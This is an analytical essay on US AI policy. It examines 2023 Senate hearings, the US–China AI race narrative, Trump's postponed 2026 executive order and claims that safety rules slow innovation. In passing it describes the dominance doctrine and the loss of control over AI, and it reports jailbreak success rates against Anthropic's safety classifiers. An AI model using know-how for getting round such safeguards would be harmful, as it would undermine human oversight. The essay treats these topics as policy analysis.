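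Leach drew on two theorists, Steven Lukes and Langdon Winner. Lukes argued that power often works unseen, by shaping what people take their own interests to be. Winner argued that general beliefs about technology affect how a society treats a particular machine. His example was a mechanical tomato harvester developed by University of California researchers, which eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs as it spread. An organisation representing farm workers sued university officials for spending tax money on it, and many people dismissed the critics as enemies of progress. Winner also thought that a society has the most choice about a technology when it is new, which is why Leach picked early hearings.

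Leach counts 21 witnesses in her account of the method, but later writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen. Her appendix lists 21, with three at each of the first three hearings and four at each of the others. The transcripts confirm the first nine names, and Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*, lists the same four people for the last hearing, so 21 is almost certainly right. The ten are probably the eight people the appendix labels only as technology industry, plus Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, whom it labels as both academia and industry. All ten appeared at the first five hearings, but those had 17 witnesses, so sixteen doesn't match that total either.

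This weakens Leach's claim that the participants "overwhelmingly" represented the industry. The eight were all company executives, and they made up 38 percent of the witnesses. Industry witnesses were a majority, 11 of 21, only if Marcus, Bengio and the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell are counted among them. But Marcus and Bengio were poor representatives of the industry. Marcus told the senators that the big companies' plan boiled down to "Trust us", and Bengio wanted licences for developers and fewer public releases of large models. Leach's claim is more accurate for the first three hearings, which dealt with AI regulation in general. Executives of OpenAI, IBM, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft were five of the nine witnesses there.

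### Large benefits and AI nationalism

Leach found three ideas about AI that industry witnesses used and senators took up: that it has tremendous potential benefits, that it is inevitable, and what she calls AI nationalism.

Altman testified in May that OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but said its current systems could not. Leach observes that senators tended to repeat such hopes without the qualification. In July, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". His remark illustrates how a claim can lose its caveats as it spreads, but it doesn't show that he got the claim from Altman, because he had already mentioned the promise of curing cancer in his opening statement in May, before any witness spoke. Leach also quotes Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois on AI's "enormous" potential, but that remark came from an opening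 statement too.

Leach thinks that talk of benefits obscured present harms. The May transcript is evidence against this. Blumenthal named housing discrimination, harassment of women and impersonation fraud in his opening statement, and Hawley later listed five risks of existing systems, from job losses to the degradation of elections. Some of her quotations also omit what the speaker said next. For example, she quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, valuing human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more, but in the July transcript he goes straight on to Alan Turing's warning that machines might take control. Her argument is better supported on environmental costs, which came up in the May hearing only when Marcus mentioned the energy used in training.

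AI nationalism is the belief that American companies promote the country's values and interests by building AI. Rijul Gupta, head of the company DeepMedia, described regulation as state-driven in China, rights-driven in Europe and market-driven in America, and warned against the Chinese approach. Leach argues that appeals to AI nationalism favour light regulation and discourage criticism, and Gupta's probably did. Leach also quotes Senator Amy Klobuchar's phrase about an American way of putting things in place, but Klobuchar was asking for guardrails so that the United States would not have to defer to other countries. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Leach presents this as part of the American approach, yet Montgomery told the senators that it was very consistent with the European Union's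 planned AI Act. Senators and witnesses could appeal to American leadership whether they wanted more regulation or less.

### The order in which people called AI unstoppable

Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey used the genie metaphor for AI almost four months before William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said that the AI "genie is already out of the bottle". Leach quotes Dally first and then says that Booker "invokes the same metaphor", to show the claim of inevitability passing from industry to senators. She also attributes another of Dally's remarks to the first hearing, where he did not testify, which makes her mistake about the order easy to miss.

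| Date | Speaker | Claim | What he favoured at the same hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Senator Booker | Nobody can put the genie back, and "there will be no pause" | Enforceable safety rules, possibly a new agency |
| 16 May 2023 | Senator Blumenthal | "The world won't wait" | Compulsory testing, liability, bans on some uses |
| 25 July 2023 | Senator Blumenthal | AI is "an inexorable flow of development" | Licences, audits, a new agency |
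| 12 September 2023 | William Dally, Nvidia | The genie is out, and no nation controls a chokepoint | Licences for high-risk services where necessary |

Booker cannot have borrowed the metaphor from Dally's testimony, and no witness in May had used it before he did. The expression is so common that the two men could easily have used it independently.

They also used it for different purposes. Booker accepted that nobody could stop AI, but not that governing it was futile, and he went on to ask how Congress should form an agency. Dally pointed out that developers had published their algorithms and open-sourced many models, which anyone could send around the world. Marcus answered Booker that there were "more genies yet to come, from more bottles", such as machines able to improve themselves. This is the best reply to the metaphor, because governments can't recall what developers have released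 but may still be able to control the next generation of models, which Altman said only a small number of companies would have the resources to train.

Other industry witnesses disagreed with Dally's claim that processors were not a chokepoint. Altman had told senators in May that the chip supply chain and the scarcity of suitable processors gave the United States ways to set international standards. In July Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged the government to secure that supply chain and keep the technology from bad actors. Nvidia sells the processors, so it had a commercial reason to deny that they were a chokepoint. That doesn't make Dally wrong, but in his opening statement he said that developers abroad had viable alternatives and didn't name any.

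Late in the May hearing, Hawley asked about an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Altman preferred safety tests to a pause of fixed length, and Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical. Soon afterwards, Blumenthal warned that adversaries were moving ahead, and Booker said nobody could enforce a pause. Marcus, who had signed the letter, agreed with Booker that a pause was unrealistic.

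The senators may have been following the witnesses. Altman had also warned earlier that day that regulation might slow American industry and let China advance faster. But Blumenthal had another source, since he sat on the Armed Services Committee and said that classified briefings on AI and national security "have abounded". Senators and witnesses had also spoken in conversations that no transcript records. Blumenthal thanked Altman and Montgomery for meeting senators privately to help guide their work, and Booker mentioned his own conversations with Altman. Dally testified too late to be Booker's source, but the industry could still have influenced him.

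Dally is the only industry witness Leach quotes who explicitly called AI unstoppable, and Leach concedes that Altman did not. Her interpretation of Altman is still persuasive. He told the senators that OpenAI released its models in stages to give people time to adapt, and that building a very powerful system in secret and then releasing it all at once would go badly. OpenAI builds the system in both cases, and he never raised the possibility of not building it.

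### Whether the claim narrowed the senators' options

In May 2023 Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. He suggested that a model able to help create novel biological agents should need a licence. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the threat of being put out of business would encourage companies to behave, Altman said that such a power should clearly be part of what an agency could do. An agency that can refuse or withdraw a licence can slow a company down, so the transcripts contradict Leach's claim that neither Altman nor Blumenthal was willing to consider regulation that would slow AI down or limit the companies' power.

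Leach also relies on Blumenthal's prediction in July that a pause would not happen. Blumenthal then compared AI to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. Leach concludes that he thought legislation to slow or meaningfully shape AI would not happen. But a lack of rules and enforcement is a reason to introduce them, and in his opening statement that day Blumenthal had proposed licences, third-party audits and legal limits on some uses.

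In September, a few days before the third hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for legislation. It had five main parts:

- Companies engaged in high-risk AI development would need a licence.
- An independent body with expertise in AI would administer and enforce the law together with other agencies.
- The law would protect national and economic security against China, Russia and other adversaries.
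- Companies would have to disclose the limits and uses of their models, label AI output, and give researchers access to data.
- Companies would be liable when their products breached privacy, violated civil rights or endangered the public, and private citizens could sue them.

When Blumenthal presented the framework, he said, "Make no mistake, there will be regulation." Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, praised it and called for licensing of advanced models. Blumenthal believed the technology was unstoppable, but he still proposed about as much regulation as anyone at the hearings wanted, short of a pause.

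Leach could reply that licensing allows development to continue and that the companies preferred it to the alternatives. Marcus warned in May about regulatory capture, in which rules keep out small competitors and achieve little else. Hawley thought agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they supervise, and wanted to let people sue instead. Senators may well have settled on options the largest companies could accept. But Leach's evidence would then be that companies influenced which rules senators chose, not that senators thought rules were hopeless.

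Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of 2023, but Congress did not pass a licensing law. Belief that AI is inevitable might have contributed by making the effort seem less worthwhile. But Congress had already failed to regulate social media and data privacy, even though, as Senator Chris Coons of Delaware noted, the industry had asked for privacy regulation. Hawley blamed the leaders of both parties for never bringing serious technology bills to a vote. The same obstacles could have stopped an AI law whatever senators believed about AI.

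The study cannot settle the matter, because Leach chose, coded and interpreted the passages alone and does not report how many belonged to each theme. She was also looking for understandings that rested on familiar ideas of progress or on the industry's view of the public interest, which made her more likely to find them. Another coder might have added a fourth understanding, that Congress had failed on social media and must not repeat the mistake. Blumenthal, Durbin, Coons, Booker and Marcus all said something like this in May. They assumed that Congress had a choice, and Hawley said outright that it was partly up to the people in the room what kind of technology AI would become.

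Leach has no comparison group either, such as hearings with few industry witnesses. The May hearing allows a small comparison, because Hawley and Blumenthal heard the same testimony about a pause. Hawley asked Montgomery whether a pause wouldn't help develop safety standards, while Blumenthal said he would be very worried about a "flat stop sign". Their different reactions must have come from something other than the testimony.

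Leach cites a better-documented case of the same process. The legal scholar Ari Waldman studied more than fifteen hearings before the Senate Commerce Committee between 2015 and 2020, and found that technology executives presented privacy as a matter of individual control at every one. He also found that reports and guidance from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, frequently deferred to the industry's own best practices. His evidence doesn't show what the regulators would have written if the executives had presented privacy differently.

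### An unstoppable technology that regulation could cripple

Leach notes that industry representatives contradicted themselves by calling AI inevitable while treating it as so fragile that anything more than light regulation might halt its progress.

The contradiction comes partly from treating several people as one speaker. Dally said that the genie was out, while Montgomery, who wanted to avoid hindering innovation, told the senators that AI systems "are within our control today". One person can also make both claims consistently, by believing that AI will advance somewhere in the world whatever Congress does but that American companies could lose their lead under heavy regulation. Altman's warning about China took this form.

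Anyone who claims that AI's course is fixed does face this contradiction, because a law that slowed the leading companies would also delay the most advanced AI until a rival caught up. Amodei thought the United States could lengthen that delay by controlling the chip supply chain, which would give it enough time to impose rigorous standards on its own companies without giving up its lead. Russell argued that there is no real trade-off between safety and innovation, because an AI system that harms people is not good AI.

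### Senators on the speed of Congress in 2026

Three years later, senators were talking more about whether Congress could keep up with AI than about whether anyone could stop it. *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI* (Kendall-Taylor, 2026) quotes two Democrats who spoke in November 2026. Ruben Gallego of Arizona said the way the Senate and House are set up "cannot match the speed of it". Chris Van Hollen of Maryland compared the Senate to a glacier and the risks of AI to a rushing stream.

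Nat Kendall-Taylor, who heads the FrameWorks Institute, argues that people who want regulation often undermine their own case by making AI sound unstoppable. He says this makes the companies seem untouchable and leaves people feeling defeated before they have begun to discuss rules. Van Hollen and Gallego were describing the limits of Congress, and neither implied that AI is ungovernable, though Van Hollen's stream does sound like a force of nature with nobody behind it. Kendall-Taylor also reports that the incoming Congress was eager to legislate, so any defeatism had not yet discouraged legislators from trying.

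The complaint that Congress moves too slowly to keep up with AI is largely true. In May 2023 Senator Dick Durbin said that the Senate was designed to slow things down, and that his committee had just approved bills on the online abuse of children after a wait of almost two decades. Senator Peter Welch of Vermont called it "impossible for Congress to keep up with the speed of technology" and concluded that the country absolutely had to have an agency for AI. Congress had created independent commissions when railroads were overriding farmers' interests and when Wall Street had no rules, and he thought it had reached the same point with AI. Congress can pass one law that lets specialists set and revise the requirements, rather than writing a new law for every model.

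An agency might also struggle to keep up with AI companies. Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, warned that companies would "run circles around" any agency that lacked money and scientific expertise. Hawley proposed lawsuits instead, which would not require Congress to anticipate each new risk, but Marcus pointed out that litigation can take a decade or more. Whether an agency could keep pace would depend on its budget, its staff and its power to delay a model's release until the agency had finished testing it, all of which Congress can decide in advance.

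## The story of an AI race between the United States and China

Senators and witnesses who doubted in 2023 that the United States could slow AI down often cited China as the reason. The race narrative was about six years old by then. Some people use it to mean only that American and Chinese companies and armed forces compete over AI. Others mean that the Chinese government is trying to build AGI before the United States does, and many of them add that the winner will dominate the world permanently. Evidence of rivalry is easy to find, but it doesn't establish that the Chinese government is racing to build AGI or that a lead would last.

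The most detailed account of how the story spread is *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 Transformer article by the journalist Yi-Ling Liu. It draws on a paper that Liu wrote with Coleman Snell, Transformer's editor Shakeel Hashim, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk. Liu discloses a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder and also funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. Liu still names the foundation among the groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on China, but her account of its role comes from people it supports.

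### From China's 2017 plan to the chip controls of 2022

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. People in American technology and defence noticed at once. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS sponsored an article in *The Atlantic* that described a contest over AI at least as consequential as the space race. The *New Yorker*, as cited by Transformer, reported that Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials the same year about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. An official who heard the claim eventually concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

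When senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 about Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, he warned them of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies. He said that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind. Here the race story and the claim that safety slows progress support each other, since a rule that slows a company down matters more if a rival is about to overtake it. In August 2026 he was still recommending "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says race talk grew from a sporadic talking point into an institutionalised position, which companies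 and security officials used against antitrust and privacy rules as well as rules on AI.

The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, gave the story official backing in 2021. Its members, many from the industry, warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". They wanted the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and the government to tighten export controls on chipmaking machines. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

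Transformer attributes these controls partly to fear that the first country to achieve AGI would gain an irreversible lead. But the administration imposed them a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Transformer also reports that senior officials became more concerned about AGI after the release. Some of the people who worked on the controls may already have been thinking about AGI, but for the rest of the government, ordinary military and commercial rivalry was enough reason to impose them.

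### The race becomes a race to AGI

By 2024 prominent authors were making the stronger claims explicitly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting view the dominance doctrine and reconstructs its steps. On this view, AI systems become able to do AI research, which speeds up progress so much that even a small lead keeps growing. The leader then uses its systems to design weapons and defences, until it can disarm its rivals with little loss to itself. The doctrine also requires that the leader can control the AI, and people who fear that AI could cause human extinction doubt this.

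Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that a lead of "mere months could be decisive". He wanted a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and electricity supply to beat China, and imagined ending the race with a deal once China could see that it had lost. Soon afterwards he launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. The fund is worth more than $1.5 billion, according to Transformer. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" in which allied democracies would scale up AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips, then offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits in return for becoming more democratic. Also in 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, according to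 Rendall and colleagues.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke an order that "hamstrung American AI companies". Republicans had promised the revocation in their platform the previous summer, so R1 cannot have been the reason for it. Amodei instead concluded from DeepSeek's release that democracies needed better models than China's and should therefore keep chips from China.

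In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. It declared in the first line that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. It proposed to remove regulatory barriers, speed up data centre construction, discourage states from regulating AI and buy more AI for the government, especially the Pentagon.

### How the story reached officials

Transformer documents at least one instance of each of the main channels:

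| Channel | Instance | What it conveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Industry-led commission | The National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | A case for military spending and export controls |
| Think-tank funding | Open Philanthropy's support for RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | Research and advice on keeping ahead of China, including a RAND draft that Amodei credited for the entente strategy |
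| Fellowships | The Horizon Fellowship, which Open Philanthropy also funded | AI specialists for congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks |
| Staff moves | Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, from CSET to the White House | People who worked on the chip controls |
| Newspaper advertisement | A full page in *The Washington Post* from Alexandr Wang, head of Scale AI, in January 2025 | "America Must Win the AI War", with a link to a five-point plan |
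| Company submission | OpenAI's comments on the Action Plan, 2025 | More than 30 mentions of China, in support of faster data-centre building, government adoption and looser copyright limits |

Some of these instances are much stronger evidence of influence than others. Nothing shows that Wang's advertisement influenced Trump. Wang also had a less public connection to the administration, since Michael Kratsios, one of Trump's top AI appointees, had been a managing director at Wang's company, Scale AI. Staff moves are better evidence, because people who held a view about China went on to work on the policy. But an administration that already wanted to contain China would have looked for such people, so their appointment may have been as much a result of the policy as a cause.

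When a decision matches an earlier request, that suggests the request had influence but does not prove it. The commission asked for controls on chipmaking equipment and got them. The Pentagon's budget request for AI more than doubled, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but the commission had wanted a fivefold rise. The Action Plan covered some of what OpenAI had asked for, but an administration committed to deregulation and construction might have proposed much of it anyway.

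Companies profited from several of these policies. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, and Palantir, which supplies software to armed forces, won contracts worth up to $10 billion while its chief executive was warning about China. But Transformer's title overstates the industry's role in creating the story. The chip controls deprived Nvidia of sales in a very large market, and some supporters of the controls came from institutions that worried mainly about catastrophic risk.

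### One story, opposite policies

Biden's officials tried to win the race by keeping advanced chips from China, while Trump's officials have tried to win it by selling them to China. In 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip there, around the time it issued an Action Plan with "Winning the Race" on the cover. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that the sales angered national security experts in Washington. The government later authorised exports of another Nvidia chip, the H200, and Modern Diplomacy's *The Power of the AI Chip* (2026) describes these exports as a new form of power signalling.

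The two administrations disagreed about what it would mean to win. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* separates a military victory from an economic one. A government that expects a war fought with AI should guard its best systems closely, even from neutral countries that might pass them on. If the competition is economic, AI is more like oil than nuclear weapons, and market share matters more. Sriram Krishnan, another of Trump's advisers, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Sacks defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". He thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own.

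Companies also chose the version of the race story that suited their business, though Anthropic and Nvidia may both have been sincere. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers who need chips, favoured tight controls on them. Nvidia, which sells the chips, said that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

Biden's and Trump's officials both believed that the United States was in an AI race with China, so that belief cannot explain why they made opposite decisions about chips. Their different expectations about AGI explain more, and so may the different companies and investors with access to each White House. The shared belief could still have affected both administrations by making large interventions easier to justify. The Trump administration says it is deregulating to beat China. However, CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from a European think tank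 on regulation, finds that the administration also asserted state influence over every layer of AI technology, mainly in the name of the race, and so brought American policy closer to China's.

Invoking China does not always get a policy passed in Washington. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was exaggerating when she told Transformer that there you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, whose supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the arms race. The ban did not become law (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). Believing in a race also did not stop Biden's officials from holding talks with China about AI in Geneva in 2024.

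### The executive order that Trump postponed in May 2026

On Wednesday 20 May 2026 the White House invited the heads of leading AI companies to watch Trump sign an executive order the next afternoon. About three hours before the ceremony, with some of the executives already in the air, officials called it off. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. He said the United States was leading China and he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead".

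The draft was mild. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that most of it consisted of instructions for the government to defend its own computers against attacks that use AI. Another section set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers could give the government access to powerful new models for up to 90 days before release, so that people could find and fix vulnerabilities. The drafters stated that nothing in that section authorised compulsory licensing.

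Reporters gave several explanations for the postponement:

- **China and the pace of development.** Sacks, who had left his White House post, phoned Trump that morning. He reportedly passed on a fear in the industry that voluntary review could harden into licensing, slow American companies and hand China the lead.
- **Industry pressure.** Semafor reported that Sacks, Elon Musk and Zuckerberg had persuaded the White House to call the signing off. Tech industry advocates feared that a slower rollout could hurt profits, according to a Reuters report in The Standard's *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* (2026).
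- **Dislike of regulation.** A source told reporters for Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) that Trump "just hates regulation", and that the order was something "doomers" wanted.
- **Scheduling.** Some of the people who spoke to reporters for Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said that several chief executives could not attend.

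The timing of the phone calls is in dispute. According to Axios, Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks all spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026) reports that Musk replied that the president "only spoke to me after declining to sign", and that Meta said the same about Zuckerberg. Neither denial covers Sacks. According to Semafor's source, OpenAI supported the order, so the industry was divided.

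Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June, twelve days after postponing it. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the text as nearly identical to the leaked draft. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes. Officials cut the government's access from up to 90 days to up to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and gave the Secretary of Commerce a role in consultations.

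These changes suggest that absent executives were not the only problem, since their absence would not have required rewriting the order. Trump probably didn't object to all government involvement, because he signed almost the same text within two weeks, although pressure from more than 60 figures in his own movement, who had asked him to make testing compulsory, may also have influenced him. The shorter window fits both the China explanation and the commercial one, because a quicker release could help protect both a company's profits and the country's lead. Trump gave the race argument as his reason, and it came up in the call that reportedly derailed the signing, so it probably contributed. The opponents gained a twelve-day delay and a shorter window in a voluntary scheme.

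Sacks's argument was also weaker when applied to AGI than to markets. A company that waits 90 days to release a model can still use the model internally and train its successor. It loses sales and users, which matters a lot if winning means getting the world to use American technology, but much less if it means building AGI first.

Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump kept to his position in September 2026, rejecting calls for a slowdown and treating AI leadership as a contest with China.

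### Whether China is racing

Chinese government plans are mostly about using AI. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive plan for the technology, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. Its goals are to spread AI applications through industry, raise growth and cope with an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, mentions AGI, but says only that China will "explore development paths" towards it. The usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests usefulness in many sectors more than a superhuman machine.

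Plans can conceal intentions, so the government's actions are better evidence. Matt Sheehan, who studies China at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the Communist Party treats AI as a tool for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. Transformer reports that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state-led attempt to reach AGI by American methods would need. Data centres large enough for such an attempt would be hard to hide.

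Chinese companies have larger ambitions than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said that they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive called it the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg headline cited by Amadori and colleagues. But these companies spend far less than American ones, according to Transformer. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from investors, including in its public offering, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. Zhipu's fundraising is a poor guide to Alibaba's spending, however, because Alibaba can pay for research out of its other businesses. Several prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and think that AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

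In any case, low spending is ambiguous evidence of whether China is racing towards AGI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that with fewer advanced chips and less capital, it wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on scale. But American export controls are one reason they have fewer chips. A supporter of the controls could argue that the United States has kept China from racing, while someone who doubts the race could argue that Beijing never wanted to. Both explanations fit the efficient models and cautious plans that China has produced, and only a long relaxation of the controls could show which is right.

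The competition between the United States and China can be real even if China isn't aiming for AGI. China's government announced in 2017 that it intended to lead the world in AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* describes a decade-long policy of military–civil fusion, which speeds the transfer of technologies such as AI to the Chinese armed forces. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), China is embedding its models in ports and power grids in countries along its Belt and Road trade routes. A government that falls behind in such uses could lose influence and security even if nobody builds AGI. If ordinary product development leads to AGI, a company such as Alibaba might build it without an order from Beijing.

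R1 also showed that American leads can be short. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, writes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. He concludes that it makes no sense to sacrifice safety rules for a lead that disappears within months. An opponent of regulation could conclude instead that a country only a few months ahead can't risk a delay of that length. Which of them is right depends on whether a temporary lead can become permanent. If it can't, losing it for a while does little harm. If AI systems soon do most AI research, as supporters of the dominance doctrine assume, a few months might matter enormously. But that would also be the most dangerous time to hurry, because the leader would have to control a technology that was changing faster than its staff could study it.

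The evidence points to a real rivalry over products, chips and military uses, but weighs against the idea that the Chinese government is committed to an all-out race to AGI. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They give three reasons for not starting such a race: the United States might lose it, fear of losing it could lead to war, and both countries could lose control of what they built.

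### How belief in a race could start one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh were already concerned about this in 2018. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, assessed the dangers of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race, such as cutting corners on safety. A false story could bring about a real race through what scholars of international relations call a security dilemma, in which measures that one state takes to protect itself make another state feel less safe:

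1. American officials come to believe that China is racing to AGI.
2. They restrict China's chips, fund their own companies and drop rules that might slow them.
3. Chinese officials see these measures, cannot tell whether the motive is defensive, and infer that the United States is trying to gain permanent dominance.
4. They pour money into chips and advanced models, keep more of their work secret, and stop listening to colleagues who want safety rules.
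5. American officials cite the Chinese response as proof that they were right, and go further.

Even a weak belief that the rival is building AI may be enough to start a race. In the version of Katja Grace's made-up payoffs where building brings a 50 percent chance of destruction, each player does best to match its rival. Suppose a player thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival is building. Abstaining is worth −10*p* on average and building is worth −1 − 5*p*, so abstaining is better only if *p* is below 20 percent. If officials in both countries start at 10 percent and a popular story raises their estimate to 30 percent, both build, although both would be better off if neither did. The threshold depends on the payoffs, but there is one whenever each side prefers to match the other.

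If the danger is low enough, however, each side in Grace's model does best to build AI no matter what it thinks its rival is doing, so the story of a race makes no difference. The story can be self-fulfilling only if each government would hold back when confident that the other would too. Some American officials would not hold back even then, because they want AI dominance for its own sake.

Abiri calls one possible result mutually assured deregulation. Each country drops safeguards because it fears that the other will get ahead, and both end up more exposed to cyberattacks, biological weapons and systems nobody can control. Dropping safeguards would make a country safer only if its lead lasted, regulation seriously slowed innovation, and the security benefits of speed outweighed the added dangers. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. His argument about the dangers is persuasive where they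 cross borders, because an engineered pathogen would threaten the country whose company built the model as well as its rivals. But the deregulation is mutual only if China is dropping its safeguards too, and China has continued to pursue its own governance of AI.

There is some evidence for parts of the sequence. The research firm Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American technology controls and China's responses as already "creating a snowball effect". After Beijing summoned Nvidia over an alleged security capability in its chips, which the company denied, UTS predicted in August 2025 that China would push harder for self-sufficiency. But China had adopted targets for making its own chips in 2015, before the race narrative took hold in Washington, so the controls could at most have strengthened an existing policy. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai when the Action Plan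 came out, and a Chinese participant at a meeting there said that the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a direct report of the harm described in step 4, but it comes from only one person.

*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, argues that the race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. Accuracy still matters for deciding what to do. American restraint might prevent a race if China is not already racing, but if China is racing for its own reasons, restraint by the United States alone would not end the race and would change who was ahead.

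Better evidence of a self-fulfilling race would be a Chinese decision to centralise computing power or set a date for AGI, together with records in which officials gave American policy as their reason. The evidence would be stronger if the decision came soon after a new American restriction, because one that came soon after a technical breakthrough might have happened anyway. The Five-Year Plan's brief mention of AGI is a small step in the direction the theory predicts, but AI had also improved a great deal by the time Chinese officials drafted it.

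Faster AI development in the United States is not enough to show that belief in a race with China had an effect, because OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI were already competing with one another. Ó hÉigeartaigh makes a similar point in the title of an essay, *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. To show an effect, a researcher would need a case in which a company or an official dropped a safeguard that domestic competition had left in place, and gave China as the reason in private as well as in public.

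## The claim that safety rules slow innovation, from SB 1047 to the EU's revision of its AI Act

The race narrative makes delay look dangerous, but it is a reason to drop safety rules only if those rules cause delay. The trade-off claim supplies that step. People who make it often run together three statements:

- Safety work takes time and money from a developer.
- Legal duties reduce innovation across an industry.
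- Slower innovation leaves a country worse off.

Heavy spending on safety by a developer doesn't necessarily slow its industry, which can speed up at the same time. Nor does a slower industry necessarily harm a country, which can gain if the products it misses would have done more harm than good.

### What safety work and safety rules cost

*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of objections to worrying about AI, describes a fear among developers that safety work adds overhead, so groups that ignore the risks will reach human-level AI faster and more cheaply. Comparing the same system with and without the safety work would test this.

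*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), a paper from Anthropic, makes such a comparison. It describes filters that check prompts and answers for dangerous content, such as help with chemical weapons. In automated tests, the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points, but they increased computation by 23.7 percent, a large expense for a company that spends much of its money on computation. In January 2026 Anthropic described a newer version that added only about 1 percent. Anthropic was measuring its own product, but the results suggest that research can make a safety measure much cheaper.

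Safety work has also made products more usable. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used a method from safety research to train OpenAI's GPT-3 on people's ratings of its answers. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original, which had 175 billion. Training the largest version took less than 2 percent of the computation that OpenAI had spent on GPT-3. The model did worse on some standard language tests, a loss the researchers called an "alignment tax" and partly reversed. OpenAI later used a similar method for ChatGPT. This was a favourable case, because the same training made the model both safer and more helpful. Some safety work, such as checking whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, does not make the product more useful to ordinary customers.

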